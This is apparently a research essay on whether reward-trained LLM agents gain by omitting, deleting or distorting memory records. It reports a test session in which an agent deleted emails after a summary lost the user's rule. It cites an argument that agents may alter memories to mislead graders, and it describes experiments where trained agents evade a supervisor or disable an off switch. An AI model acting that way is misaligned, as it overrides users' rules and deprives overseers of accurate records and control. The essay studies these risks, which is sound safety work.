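# Incentives for reward-trained agents to forget, omit or distort stored information

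## What is at issue when a trained agent writes its own memory?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file system or an email account. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent that works for hours or days has to write down some of what it has seen for later use. Some developers now train the model itself, by reinforcement learning, to choose what to write down. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a high score, and the score often measures only whether the task succeeded. This raises a worry in AI safety that an agent might score better if its record lacks a rule, an error or a correction.

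*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test session in which an agent lost a user's rule when its history was summarised. The user asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied at first. Once the session had passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the software replaced the history with a summary that left out the rule and restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A scripted message then told the agent to carry on, without authorising any deletion, and the agent deleted ten emails. Wang and colleagues built the test after press reports of an email-deletion incident earlier in 2026. They prompted the model for a summary without training it to write one, so the session shows what can happen when a rule is lost but provides no evidence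 about the role of reward.

### Memory records and the policies that write them

A memory record is text that an agent saves for later use, either outside the current prompt or in a summary that it carries forward. Some records are kept in an external store, such as a folder of notes or a database that the agent can search. Others come from compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. The same page advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt when the default summary drops something a later turn needs.

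The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the latest message or tool result, what it has retrieved from memory, and its current goals. It then updates its memory based on the action and the result. An update can merge entries, resolve contradictions or delete entries. Because memory shapes later actions, which in turn shape what is stored next, a single bad entry can do damage for many steps.

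The write policy is the learned rule by which an agent decides what to store, change, summarise or delete. The reader is whoever later acts on the record, which may be the same model, another model, a user or a grader. Not every agent has a learned write policy. Du distinguishes systems that follow fixed rules (summarise every so many turns, expire entries after so many days), systems that prompt the model to manage its own memory, and systems that train it to do so. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) divides the trained systems into those that fine-tune the model on memory operations and those that use reinforcement learning to optimise memory decisions for their long-term effect on the task. Most measurements of lost information come from agents that were only prompted to summarise.

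The idea of treating a memory write as an action is older than language-model agents. *Learning Policies with External Memory* gave a reinforcement learner a few bits of storage and actions that change them. In *The act of remembering* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues had their agent choose two actions at every step, one that modifies the environment and one that modifies the memory. The idea has since reached commercial products. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction.

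In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model's rule for assigning a probability to each possible next output, given its input text. The reward is a number that a grader gives an attempt, for instance 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm runs many attempts and adjusts the policy to make outputs that preceded high rewards more likely. An attempt may contain hundreds of outputs and end in a single reward, so the algorithm also needs a method of credit assignment, which determines which of those outputs to make more or less likely.

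*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer to summarise its own context. During training, Composer works until it reaches a fixed length, is asked to summarise its context, and continues from the summary. One attempt can include several such stretches of work. The training algorithm applies the final reward to every token the model produced during the attempt, including the summaries. Over many attempts, the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of summary that tend to precede success and less likely to write those that tend to precede failure.

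Cassano and Rush expect this to weed out summaries that lose critical information. But under this scheme, information is critical only to the extent that losing it lowers the final reward. Composer's reward for a summary is an outcome reward, a training score computed only from a task's final result. A developer could add a faithfulness reward, which scores how accurately or completely a record reflects what happened or what somebody said.

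### What a record can lose

The clearest case is a side constraint, a user's or operator's rule on how a task may be done that leaves the goal unchanged. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to tell Sarah he will be late and, from now on, to show him every draft before sending it. The task still makes sense without the second request, so nobody may notice if it is lost. Du imagines an instruction, given on day one, never to call the production database directly, which survives the first round of summarising but is gone by the third. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what not to do about six times as often as specifications of what to build.

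Rewarding task success often encourages an agent to record its own mistakes rather than omit them. Du describes a debugging assistant without memory that on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Such an agent would score better if it wrote its errors down. Cassano and Rush print a summary that Composer wrote while trying to make the video game Doom run on an unusual simulated machine. The summary condenses more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000, yet it includes a list of errors and a fault that remained unsolved. Cursor chose this summary for publication, so it is weak evidence of what a typical summary contains, but it shows that the argument about reward cannot cover all mistakes. The argument applies only to mistakes whose record would not help with the rest of the task or would hinder it, such as accidentally deleting a file that the final test never uses.

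An agent can apply a user's corrections too broadly, as well as fail to retain them. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format three times, and the agent infers and stores a lasting preference for putting the day before the month. This entry is useful, but it is wrong if all three corrections concerned a single client's invoices.

Records also describe what the agent did and what it is allowed to do. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that a request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to carry out later high-stakes tasks without checking first. The user had given that permission, but only for the clean-up. Some of these failures arose when the agents wrote the memory and others when they acted on it, so a faulty outcome does not always mean that the record was faulty.

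An agent can delete, omit or distort any of this content. Deletion removes an entry from a store. An omission occurs when a record lacks something its reader would need, whether the agent deleted it or never wrote it down. In compaction, omission has nearly the same effect as deletion, because the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless the software keeps the old history accessible. A distorted record includes the event or instruction but changes its meaning. Some distortions are self-serving framing, which makes the agent's conduct look better or its permissions look wider than they were. For example, a record might read "User approved the clean-up" when the user had approved a list of five files and the agent removed twelve.

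### Loss, incentive and intention

People often conflate three claims about these failures: that information is lost, that reward favours the loss, and that the agent intends it. Each needs its own evidence. Comparing the record with what happened shows whether information was lost. Reward favours the loss if the agent can expect more reward with the poorer record than with the fuller one. Even then, training may not have caused the loss, because the model may have left out the same things before it was trained on that reward. Only comparing models before and after training, or models trained on different rewards, provides evidence about the cause.

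Intention requires still more. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that can be tested on behaviour. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money had been coming anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, since he would still have wanted the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed regardless.

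The same test applies to a summary that omits the user's rule. Suppose the rule were certain to be missing from what the agent sees later, whatever the agent wrote. If the agent would then have no preference between the short summary and a longer one that includes the rule, losing the rule was its aim. If it would still prefer the short summary because that leaves more room for work, losing the rule was a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car.

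A model can have an incentive to omit information without intending to omit it. The kind of training algorithm that Cassano and Rush describe makes a summary more likely when a high reward follows it, whatever the model's reasons for writing it. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on this family of algorithms, disputes the common expectation that very capable trained policies will aim at reward. Even if the essay is right, we can still expect training to make summaries that leave out rules more common wherever they earn more reward.

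Cursor has reported a similar case that did not involve memory. Because of a quirk in the reward, its model Composer was not penalized for code it did not write, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor could find and fix the fault without settling what Composer wanted.

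### The write decision as a diagram

Decision theorists represent problems like this with influence diagrams, graphs in which squares stand for decisions, circles for uncertain events and diamonds for utilities. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000) traces these diagrams to work by Howard and Matheson in 1981. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the event or utility depends on whatever the arrow comes from. An arrow into a square means that the decision-maker knows whatever the arrow comes from when deciding. A policy gives the probability of each available choice for each possible state of the decision-maker's knowledge, and a strategy is a set of policies, one per decision. A strategy's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all possible courses of events, each multiplied by its probability under the strategy.

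Traditional influence diagrams assume no forgetting, meaning that the decision-maker still knows at each decision everything he knew at earlier ones. Under this assumption, a policy can grow very quickly with the number of steps. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled, Hansen and Yuan, 2013) uses the example of a robot that finds its way through a maze by sensing walls in four directions. If each sensor reports only wall or no wall, the robot can face 16 different readings at one step, 256 different sequences over two steps and more than a million over five, and a policy with full recall needs an entry for each. A limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID, drops the no-forgetting assumption. In the paper's limited-memory version, the robot chooses using its current readings and past moves, but not its earlier readings.

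The standard example, which Nilsson and Lauritzen take from their earlier work, is a pig breeder who raises pigs for four months and then sells them. A pig may catch a disease, and a diseased pig can be sold only for slaughter, at well below the price of a healthy breeding animal. Once a month a vet runs a test that is sometimes wrong, and someone must decide whether to pay for treatment. The breeder keeps no records of individual pigs, so each decision rests on that month's test alone, though earlier results could help in judging a doubtful one. The diagram therefore has no arrow from an earlier test to a later treatment.

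The breeder's forgetfulness is fixed. But suppose he may write one word on a card each month, and next month he will see only the card and the new test. What to write is now a separate decision, and it can be judged only by what he does later. An agent with a write policy is in the same position.

The diagram has five parts, connected by arrows in this order: observation, write decision, memory record, later action, reward. The observation is everything the agent has seen so far, including the user's rules and its own errors. Another arrow runs directly from the observation to the reward because the facts of the case also affect the score. No arrow runs from the observation to the later action, because by then the agent knows about the past only through the record. With a pure outcome reward, no arrow runs directly from the record to the reward, so the record can affect the score only by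 changing what the agent does.

The write policy affects the score because the agent forgets. Nilsson and Lauritzen call a piece of information non-requisite for a decision if it adds nothing about the utilities at stake, given the choice made and everything else known at the time. Perfect recall would add arrows to the diagram from the observation and the write decision to the later action. The record would then be non-requisite, because it would repeat what the agent already knew, and an ideal decision-maker would score the same however it wrote the record.

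A strategy in such a diagram has separate policies for writing and for acting, and training can change one without changing the other. A frozen reader is a reading model whose weights do not change while the write policy is trained. With a frozen reader, training can alter the later action only by altering what the reader sees.

### Who has raised the concern

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) is an early and direct statement of the problem. DeChant argues that if an agent's reward depends on a measure of performance that it reports from memory, the agent may find that altering its memory of its actions earns more reward than changing the actions. In this version of the problem, the agent gains by misinforming a grader that relies on its record. DeChant concludes that agents should not be able to edit their memories. He accepts that a memory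 has to be "edited" when the agent creates it. This is a large exception for an agent that writes a new summary every time its context fills up.

Du's survey comes closer to addressing the case where the record misleads the agent itself. After praising systems that learn by reinforcement when to store and discard information, Du warns that learned forgetting could delete safety-critical information. The warning is one sentence in a list of open problems that includes the cost of training and poor transfer to new tasks, and Du gives no mechanism or experiment to support it. Du later asks how designers could guarantee that safety-critical records survive when an agent consolidates its memory, but doesn't answer the question.

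*Governance Decay* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier compaction methods, which it says optimise for task accuracy or throughput without measuring whether rules survive the rewriting. Wang and colleagues observe that compactors prioritise continuing the task, keeping objectives, working state and next steps. An outcome reward could teach a model these priorities, but a sentence in a summarisation prompt could also produce them without training.

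## When could an agent earn more reward by keeping a worse record?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under several assumptions, a person who maximises expected utility cannot expect to do worse by looking at free and accurate information before choosing. If those assumptions held for every agent with a memory, no reward could favour the loss of a rule or an error report. But an agent that writes notes for its own later use can break most of them.

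### Why free information should not hurt

The core of the argument is older than Good's proof. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage as saying that "the person is free to ignore the observation." A person who learns more can still choose anything he could have chosen before, so at worst he ends up where he would have been without the new information.

Good turned this into a comparison of two sums, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step. A person must choose one of several acts and can first run an experiment with several possible outcomes. Let f(j, k) be the probability of outcome k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that outcome. Without the experiment, he has to settle on one act for all outcomes, and the best he can expect is the largest total that any single act achieves.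 With the experiment, he can pick the best act for each outcome separately, and this sum is never smaller:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

An agent that makes the best use of an accurate note can expect more reward than it would without the note, unless the same act is best whatever the note contains. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in either of two files, and an agent has time to repair only one. Without a note it succeeds half the time, and with an accurate note about which file has the bug it succeeds every time. A note about the weather would leave its chance of success at one half.

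Good also applied the result to information a person already has. He treated existing evidence as a record and consulting it as a further observation, so the record is worth consulting as long as doing so takes practically no time or effort. The same reasoning applies to an agent reading its own notes.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment (an imperfect source of information) more informative than another if it allows every level of risk that the other allows, whatever the losses. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test, which is whether someone with the signal from the better experiment could produce the signal from the worse one by adding random noise. A summary that includes a user's rule passes this test against the same summary without it, because anyone with the longer version could produce the shorter one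 by deleting the rule. The longer summary is therefore at least as good for an ideal reader on every possible task.

The equivalence also works in the other direction, which matters when summaries have a fixed length. If one summary keeps the user's rules and another uses the same space for error messages, neither contains enough information to reproduce the other. Each is therefore better for some tasks, and the choice between them depends on what the reward measures.

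Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof assumes the person who later acts on the information will revise their beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule and then maximise expected utility. It also assumes that learning something doesn't change the value of any act in a given state of the world. This second assumption fails in Schwarz's example of a person who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but not after seeing a plot summary that names the villain. Good required that the cost of collecting and using the evidence be negligible, and Wheeler adds that the person's preferences must stay the same.

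Good's theorem also differs from training in that it concerns what a person expects by his own probabilities, whereas a training algorithm counts actual successes. Torsell describes a 1931 argument by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson that comes closer to training. She showed that over many bets a better-informed bettor will actually gain at least as much as a less informed one, provided that the probabilities guiding the bets match the actual frequencies. A badly calibrated model has no such guarantee, and a true sentence can lead it to a worse choice.

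According to Wheeler, most theorists believe that extra information can hurt a player in a game but never a lone decision-maker. He disputes the claim about lone decision-makers when their uncertainty is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A more basic question for agents with a memory is whether they count as lone decision-makers, since the same model may have different incentives when it writes a note and when it reads it.

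### How each assumption can fail

Every line in a summary takes up room that the agent could use for the task, and a developer may also deduct points for length. If a line would raise expected reward by 0.01 but storing it would lower reward by 0.02, the agent earns more by leaving it out. An agent therefore tends to drop the lines that add the least reward for the space they take up. A side constraint that the grader never checks may add no reward, so it can be among the first lines the agent drops, even if following it would never have slowed the agent down.

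Savage's argument also requires that the reader be free to ignore what it reads. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model that finds a rule in its summary will often follow it whether or not doing so helps the score. Suppose the rule is to show the user every draft before sending it. A reader that only maximized the score could send the draft anyway, but an obedient reader waits for the user and may run out of time. The write policy then earns more reward by leaving the rule out, because that is the only way it can change what an obedient reader does.

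This can happen even when the same model writes the summary and later acts on it. Training can weaken the model's habit of copying rules into the summary without weakening its separate habit of obeying rules in its context. The incentive to omit rules is strongest when the model reliably obeys the ones it reads, because a model that ignored inconvenient rules would gain only the saved space by leaving them out.

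In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model a person who hides bad news from himself for a similar reason. He learns about his own ability today and must decide tomorrow whether to take on a demanding project. The project requires effort c and, with probability θ, succeeds and later brings a benefit V. Today he wants his later self to go ahead whenever θV exceeds c. But tomorrow the effort will be immediate and the benefit still distant, so his later self will multiply the benefit by a factor β below 1 and go ahead only if βθV exceeds c.

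Forgetting can help him. In an invented example, V is 100, c is 40 and β is 0.7. Half the time he receives bad news and θ is 0.5; otherwise θ is 0.8. After bad news, today's self values the project at 50, which is more than its cost of 40, so he wants it done. The later self would value it at only 35 and give up. If the later self did not remember the news, he might put θ at the average of 0.65, value the project at 45.5 and go ahead. Today's self therefore gains by making the bad news harder to recall.

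The later self in Bénabou and Tirole's model knows that he tends to lose bad news, so he does not take a blank memory as proof of good news. In the example, forgetting still helps, because even someone who always forgot bad news would estimate θ at 0.65. With other numbers, his suspicion would cancel the benefit, or his inflated confidence would lead him into projects that he should have refused. Similarly, a language-model agent would gain little by omitting rules from a summary if the reader treated their absence as suspicious and checked with the user.

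In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the earlier and later selves conflict because they weigh effort differently. Here they conflict because the later self, reading the record, gives weight to a user's rule that the reward leaves out. The person in their model suppresses information because he anticipates what his later self will do, whereas a training algorithm can produce the same result by reinforcing summaries that happened to precede success.

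An agent may also earn more by keeping a worse record when someone else reads the record and reacts to its contents. In DeChant's case, a grader scores the agent from its own account of what it did, so an honest account of a failure lowers the score. Another party's reaction can also lower the agent's reward when that party knows only that the agent has information, not what the information is. Wheeler describes a game by Martin Osborne in which two players do not know which of two states the world is in, and each earns 2. If the second player learns the state, and the first knows that he has learned it, the first switches to a safer move and the second earns at most 1.5. The second player would therefore be better off refusing the information, even though it is true and free.

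An agent could have a similar incentive to keep a worse record if a supervisor punished knowingly breaking a rule more severely than breaking it in ignorance. A record containing the rule would then be evidence against the agent, so omitting it could reduce the penalty. Forgetting can also benefit everyone involved. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies players who can verifiably commit to forgetting, and suggests that language-model agents could do this inside secure hardware. A seller of information may refuse to let a buyer inspect it, since the buyer could then keep it without paying. If the buyer can prove that he will forget the information unless he pays, the sale can go ahead. This benefit depends on the other party knowing about the forgetting, whereas a user whose rule disappears from a summary usually doesn't know.

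Finally, the reader may use true information badly. A language model may give too much weight to an old error message that no longer matters, or spend steps on a warning about a file it will never open. Schwarz gives an example in which even a sensible chooser does worse because he reads a note. A psychologist has predicted which of two boxes the chooser would pick without any evidence, and has put a dollar in that box. Without the note, the chooser can expect to get the dollar. If he reads a note that says which box holds the dollar, and he is 90% confident that the note is right, he will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

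The content an agent is likely to lose depends on the failure. Limited storage and distraction give it an incentive to drop anything the task does not need, including harmless rules and stale facts. If whoever reads the record will obey it, the incentive is to drop the particular rules that reduce reward when followed. If a grader reacts to the record, the agent has an incentive to omit whatever would provoke the reaction, such as an admission of error. If a trained agent drops rules and background facts at the same rate, a lack of space is the more likely explanation.

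### What an incentive is in an influence diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses influence diagrams to work out what behaviour an objective encourages. It defines a variable's value of information as the highest expected utility the decision-maker can attain when he observes the variable before deciding, minus the highest he can attain when he does not. The difference can be zero but never negative, because both figures assume he makes the best possible use of what he knows.

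When reward depends only on the outcome and breaking rules carries no penalty, a user's side constraint usually has no value of information for the later action, as Everitt and colleagues define the term. An agent that cared only about the score would do equally well without knowing the constraint, unless it also contained a hint about the task. But an agent that reads the constraint and obeys it may give up a higher-scoring action, so recording the constraint can lower expected reward even when its value of information is zero.

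An instrumental control incentive concerns influence instead of knowledge. Take a variable X that the agent's decision affects, and imagine changing X to what it would have been under some other decision, d, while everything else the decision affects stays as it was. If this changes expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In the paper's notation, for a decision-maker who knows pa when deciding, the condition is

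E[U with X set to X_d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what he clicks on, so the system has an incentive to shape those opinions. For instance, it could show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. The system has no instrumental control incentive on anything that doesn't affect clicks, even if every optimal policy changes it as a side effect.

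A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a utility. "Admits" means that some probabilities and utilities compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive. This graphical criterion is complete, meaning that no test based on the graph alone could rule out more cases.

The memory diagram has such a path, from the write decision through the record and the later action to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on both the record and the later action. This is true of every useful memory. A careful note about a bug and the loss of an inconvenient rule both improve the score along this path, and the graph does not distinguish between them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives, so anyone who wants to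 know whether the agent earns more by keeping a better or a worse record has to put in numbers.

In the recommender example, the designer can remove the incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with his original opinions, so the reward no longer depends on how the posts affect him. The designer can't similarly cut the link between an agent's record and its later actions, because an agent that never acted on its record would have no use for one.

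### When the reader also learns

Everitt and colleagues proved their criteria for diagrams with a single decision, but a memory involves at least two, writing and acting. If the reader is frozen, the probability of each later action depends only on the record and whatever else the reader sees, so the later action becomes a chance node, meaning an uncertain event. Everitt and colleagues note that earlier work reduced larger problems to single decisions in this way, by fixing the later policies. The criteria therefore apply to systems such as Memory-R1, which trains a memory manager while the model that answers from its records stays fixed. If the agent writes several summaries in one attempt, the analyst must also fix the rules for writing the later ones, or treat the choice of the whole writing policy as one decision.

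When training changes both writer and reader, the best rule for each depends on the rule the other follows. Suppose the writer marks a file "ready." The reader should go ahead if the writer uses this word only after all the tests have passed, but should run the tests first if the writer uses it for every file it has opened. The writer, in turn, needs to know how the reader will interpret its words to choose them well.

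Influence diagrams without this problem are called soluble. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes the definition from Nilsson and Lauritzen. The definition attaches a new node to each decision to represent the rule followed there. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, the rules at decisions earlier in that order give no further information about the utilities it can affect, given the choice made there and everything known at that point.

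The memory diagram fails this test in both possible orders:

- With writing placed first, the test is whether the writing rule gives the reader any information about the reward beyond the record and the reader's own action. It does, because what "ready" implies about the files depends on how the writer uses the word, and the state of the files affects the score.
- With acting placed first, the test is whether the reader's rule gives the writer any information about the reward beyond the original observation and the words written. It does, because the reader's rule determines what happens next.

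The diagram is insoluble because the agent forgets the original observation. If the reader could also see that observation, the diagram would be soluble with the writing decision placed first, because the reader would know the state of the files directly and would not need to know how the writer chose its words.

Van Merwijk and colleagues proved a complete criterion for when information about chance events can be valuable in soluble influence diagrams with several decisions. They left instrumental control incentives to future work, so neither their result nor the single-decision one gives a complete test for a writer and reader that learn together.

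The incentive remains. At any point in training, the single-decision analysis shows what the writer could gain if the reader's current rule stayed fixed. But the writer's best response may change as soon as that rule does. The writer and reader can also get stuck when the notes are uninformative and the reader ignores them, because neither has a reason to change unless the other does. Better notes and closer reading together might still raise the score.

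### A worked example

An invented example shows when a rule is worth keeping. A user tells an agent to ask before changing any shared file, and the software later replaces the history with a summary the agent writes. The grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the summary includes the rule, the agent follows it, spends time waiting for answers and succeeds in 60% of attempts. If the summary omits the rule, the agent changes the files without asking and succeeds in 95%. The grader catches a violation with probability q and then deducts c. Storing the rule lowers the reward by k.

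Keeping the rule gives an expected reward of 0.60 − k, and omitting it gives 0.95 − qc. Keeping it pays only if

qc ≥ 0.35 + k.

Suppose k is 0.01. If the grader catches every violation, a deduction of 0.36 makes the two options equal. If it catches one in ten, the deduction has to be 3.6, more than three times the reward for completing the task. With a pure outcome reward, qc is zero and the inequality cannot hold.

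The example also meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive. With a frozen reader and no penalties or storage costs, the best policy omits the rule and has an expected reward of 0.95. Replacing only the record with the one that includes the rule lowers the expected reward to 0.60. This difference means the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the record. It also has one on the later action, because the record affects the reward only through what the reader does.

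Suppose instead that the reader ignores the rule and succeeds 95% of the time whether or not it is stored, while storing it reduces the agent's reward by 0.01. The agent still earns more by omitting the rule, but it has no instrumental control incentive on the later action, which would be the same either way. The user loses his rule in both versions, but the agent gains by changing what the reader does only in the first.

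Most readers fall between these extremes. Let h be the share of attempts in which the reader obeys a stored rule. With no penalty or storage cost, omitting the rule raises expected reward by 0.35 × h. The gain is 0.35 if the reader always obeys and 0.175 if it obeys half the time. Developers who make a model more likely to obey the rules it sees may therefore strengthen the incentive to leave those rules out of the summary, unless they also change how they reward it.

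If the reader is trained too, the agent can also reach 95% by storing the rule and learning to disregard it. This scores the same as omitting the rule and still changes the user's files without his consent, but it leaves a record that an auditor could compare with the agent's actions. Which behavior the agent learns may depend on what the model does at the start of training. A model that rarely disobeys a visible rule but often leaves one out of a summary gives the algorithm more examples of omission to reinforce.

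None of this applies if asking first helps. On tasks where the user answers quickly and his answers prevent mistakes, the agent might succeed 97% of the time with the rule and 95% without it. The rule would then not be a binding constraint, and the agent would earn more outcome reward by keeping it, as long as storing it reduced reward by less than 0.02. Whether keeping the same instruction raises reward therefore depends on the training tasks. If a simulated user never replied, nearly every instruction to ask would become a binding constraint.

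### Why accidental omissions matter

Training can reinforce an omission only if the omission happens. Suppose the agent faces a two-way choice and omits the rule with probability p. With no penalty or storage cost, its expected reward is 0.60 + 0.35p. A model represents such a choice by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts these in proportion to how much the expected reward would change. That gradient is

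p(1 − p) × 0.35.

If the agent omits the rule in 1% of its summaries, the gradient is about 0.0035. If it omits the rule in 30%, the gradient is 0.0735, about 21 times as large. If it never omits the rule, the gradient is zero, and the reward has no effect on the choice, however much the agent could gain by omitting it.

The difference in speed is larger than you might infer from these two figures, because a low rate of omission keeps the gradient small for a long time. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, an agent that starts with a 1% omission rate takes about 30 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 30%. Actual training works from samples, which makes rare behaviour even harder to reinforce. If the algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task, about 8% of such groups include at least one summary without the rule when the omission rate is 1%, compared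 with about 94% when it is 30%.

How often agents drop rules before any training on reward therefore matters a great deal, because a model that already loses rules through careless summarising produces the variation that an outcome reward can select from. The omission rates measured in prompted agents help predict how quickly reward could lead agents to omit rules, but they are not evidence that it has done so.

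Penalties and storage costs change the last factor in the formula from 0.35 to 0.35 + k − qc. When the expected penalty, qc, exceeds 0.35 + k, the gradient turns negative and training makes omissions rarer. The decline slows as omissions become rare, for the same reason that training was slow to make them common.

The formula simplifies a good deal. A real summary has hundreds of tokens, and the model may weaken the rule instead of keeping or dropping it. The model's weights also affect many other outputs, so training on one task can change how it treats rules in another. The formula shows which way the reward pushes this one choice and how the starting rate affects how fast that choice changes, but not how many training steps a real model would need.

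### Why an incentive is not yet behaviour

The calculation also assumes that the algorithm changes the policy to increase the expected reward of the whole attempt, which not every learning algorithm does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when a supervisor sometimes overrides an agent, so that the action carried out differs from the one its policy chose. Some algorithms learn to get around the supervisor, while others learn as if there were no supervisor.

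In one of their environments, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time the environment sends it to the other place. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3 respectively. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

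Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on this problem 100 times each, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same behaviour.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | What it does in simulation | What it tries to do in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw |
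| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw |

Evolution strategies, which test variations of a whole policy and favour those that score well, found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, where it earned a reward of 3. Q-learning never learned to allow for the supervisor, who kept catching it, because it values each action as if the agent could take the best action at every later step. Virtual Sarsa failed in the same way because it estimates future value from the actions its policy would choose. Empirical Sarsa uses the actions actually carried out, so it learned to predict the override in reality and avoided it by staying in the simulation.

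Ignoring interference can make an algorithm safer in some situations and less safe in others. In another test, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which ignore interference, left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. But when the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves erratic, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two learned to avoid it.

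None of these agents needed to be told about the supervisor. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's problem so that the method of interference influences the policy through training, and each decision depends only on the current state. Their original diagram has an arrow from the method of interference to the policy, which could suggest that the agent observes the method when deciding. Training could likewise adapt a write policy to the grader, fitting it to the values of q and c even if neither ever appeared in the model's input.

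Whether an agent learns to keep a worse record depends on how the algorithm assigns credit to the step that writes to memory. Cursor's scheme for Composer applies the final reward to the tokens of each summary, so any reward gained through an omission would reinforce that omission. This is closer to the whole-policy search in Langlois and Everitt's experiments than to Q-learning. The comparison is only suggestive, since they did not test the policy-gradient methods commonly used to train language models, and their environments had a handful of states or a small grid.

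Their results are also relevant to software that puts a deleted rule back into the summary before the agent continues. Like the supervisor, such software replaces the action the write policy chose with a different one. If it usually, but not always, restored the rule, an algorithm like Q-learning could go on deleting the rule as if it would stay deleted. An algorithm that maximised the reward of the whole attempt could learn to work around the restoration, for example by adding a sentence that makes the restored rule look out of date.

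## What do the rewards used to train memory measure?

Most published systems that train memory by reinforcement learning score the answer to a question or the result of software tests, which is close to the pure outcome reward in the worked example. A few also reward well-formed memory operations or penalise storing too much.

Du compares a good memory to a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to choosing good actions. Under an outcome reward, good actions are those that raise the score.

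### How Memory-R1 trains its memory manager

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a model to keep a store of facts from long conversations. A memory manager writes to the store and an answer agent reads from it. Yan and colleagues trained the two separately and froze the answer agent while the manager learned. The manager's training works like this:

1. A language model reads a new turn of the conversation and extracts a fact worth remembering, such as that Andrew has adopted a second dog, Scout.
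2. The software retrieves related entries from the store, such as one about Andrew's first dog, Buddy.
3. The manager chooses to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing, and writes any new text.
4. The frozen answer agent uses the resulting store to answer a question, such as how many dogs Andrew has.
5. The grader gives 1 if the answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the algorithm adjusts the manager accordingly.

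Nobody labels the manager's choice as right or wrong. It counts as good if the answer agent then gets the question right.

The manager receives only the facts that the extracting model passes on. If that model misses a user's rule, the rule is lost before the manager acts, so the manager's reward cannot be the cause. A correction can also be lost because of the prompt. In the manager's instructions, the example of deletion has "Loves cheese pizza" in the store and "Dislikes cheese pizza" as a new fact. The sample output deletes the old entry but never records the dislike.

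Yan and colleagues give two examples in which training improved the record. In the first, the untrained manager assumed that a dog named Scout had replaced another named Buddy, so it deleted two entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager updated the entry about Buddy to cover both dogs. In the second, a speaker named Joanna loves turtles but is allergic to them. The untrained manager deleted the record that she loves turtles, while the trained one kept it alongside the allergy. But the trained manager also wrote that she is allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches." An exact-match reward penalises this mistake only if it leads the answer agent to a wrong answer.

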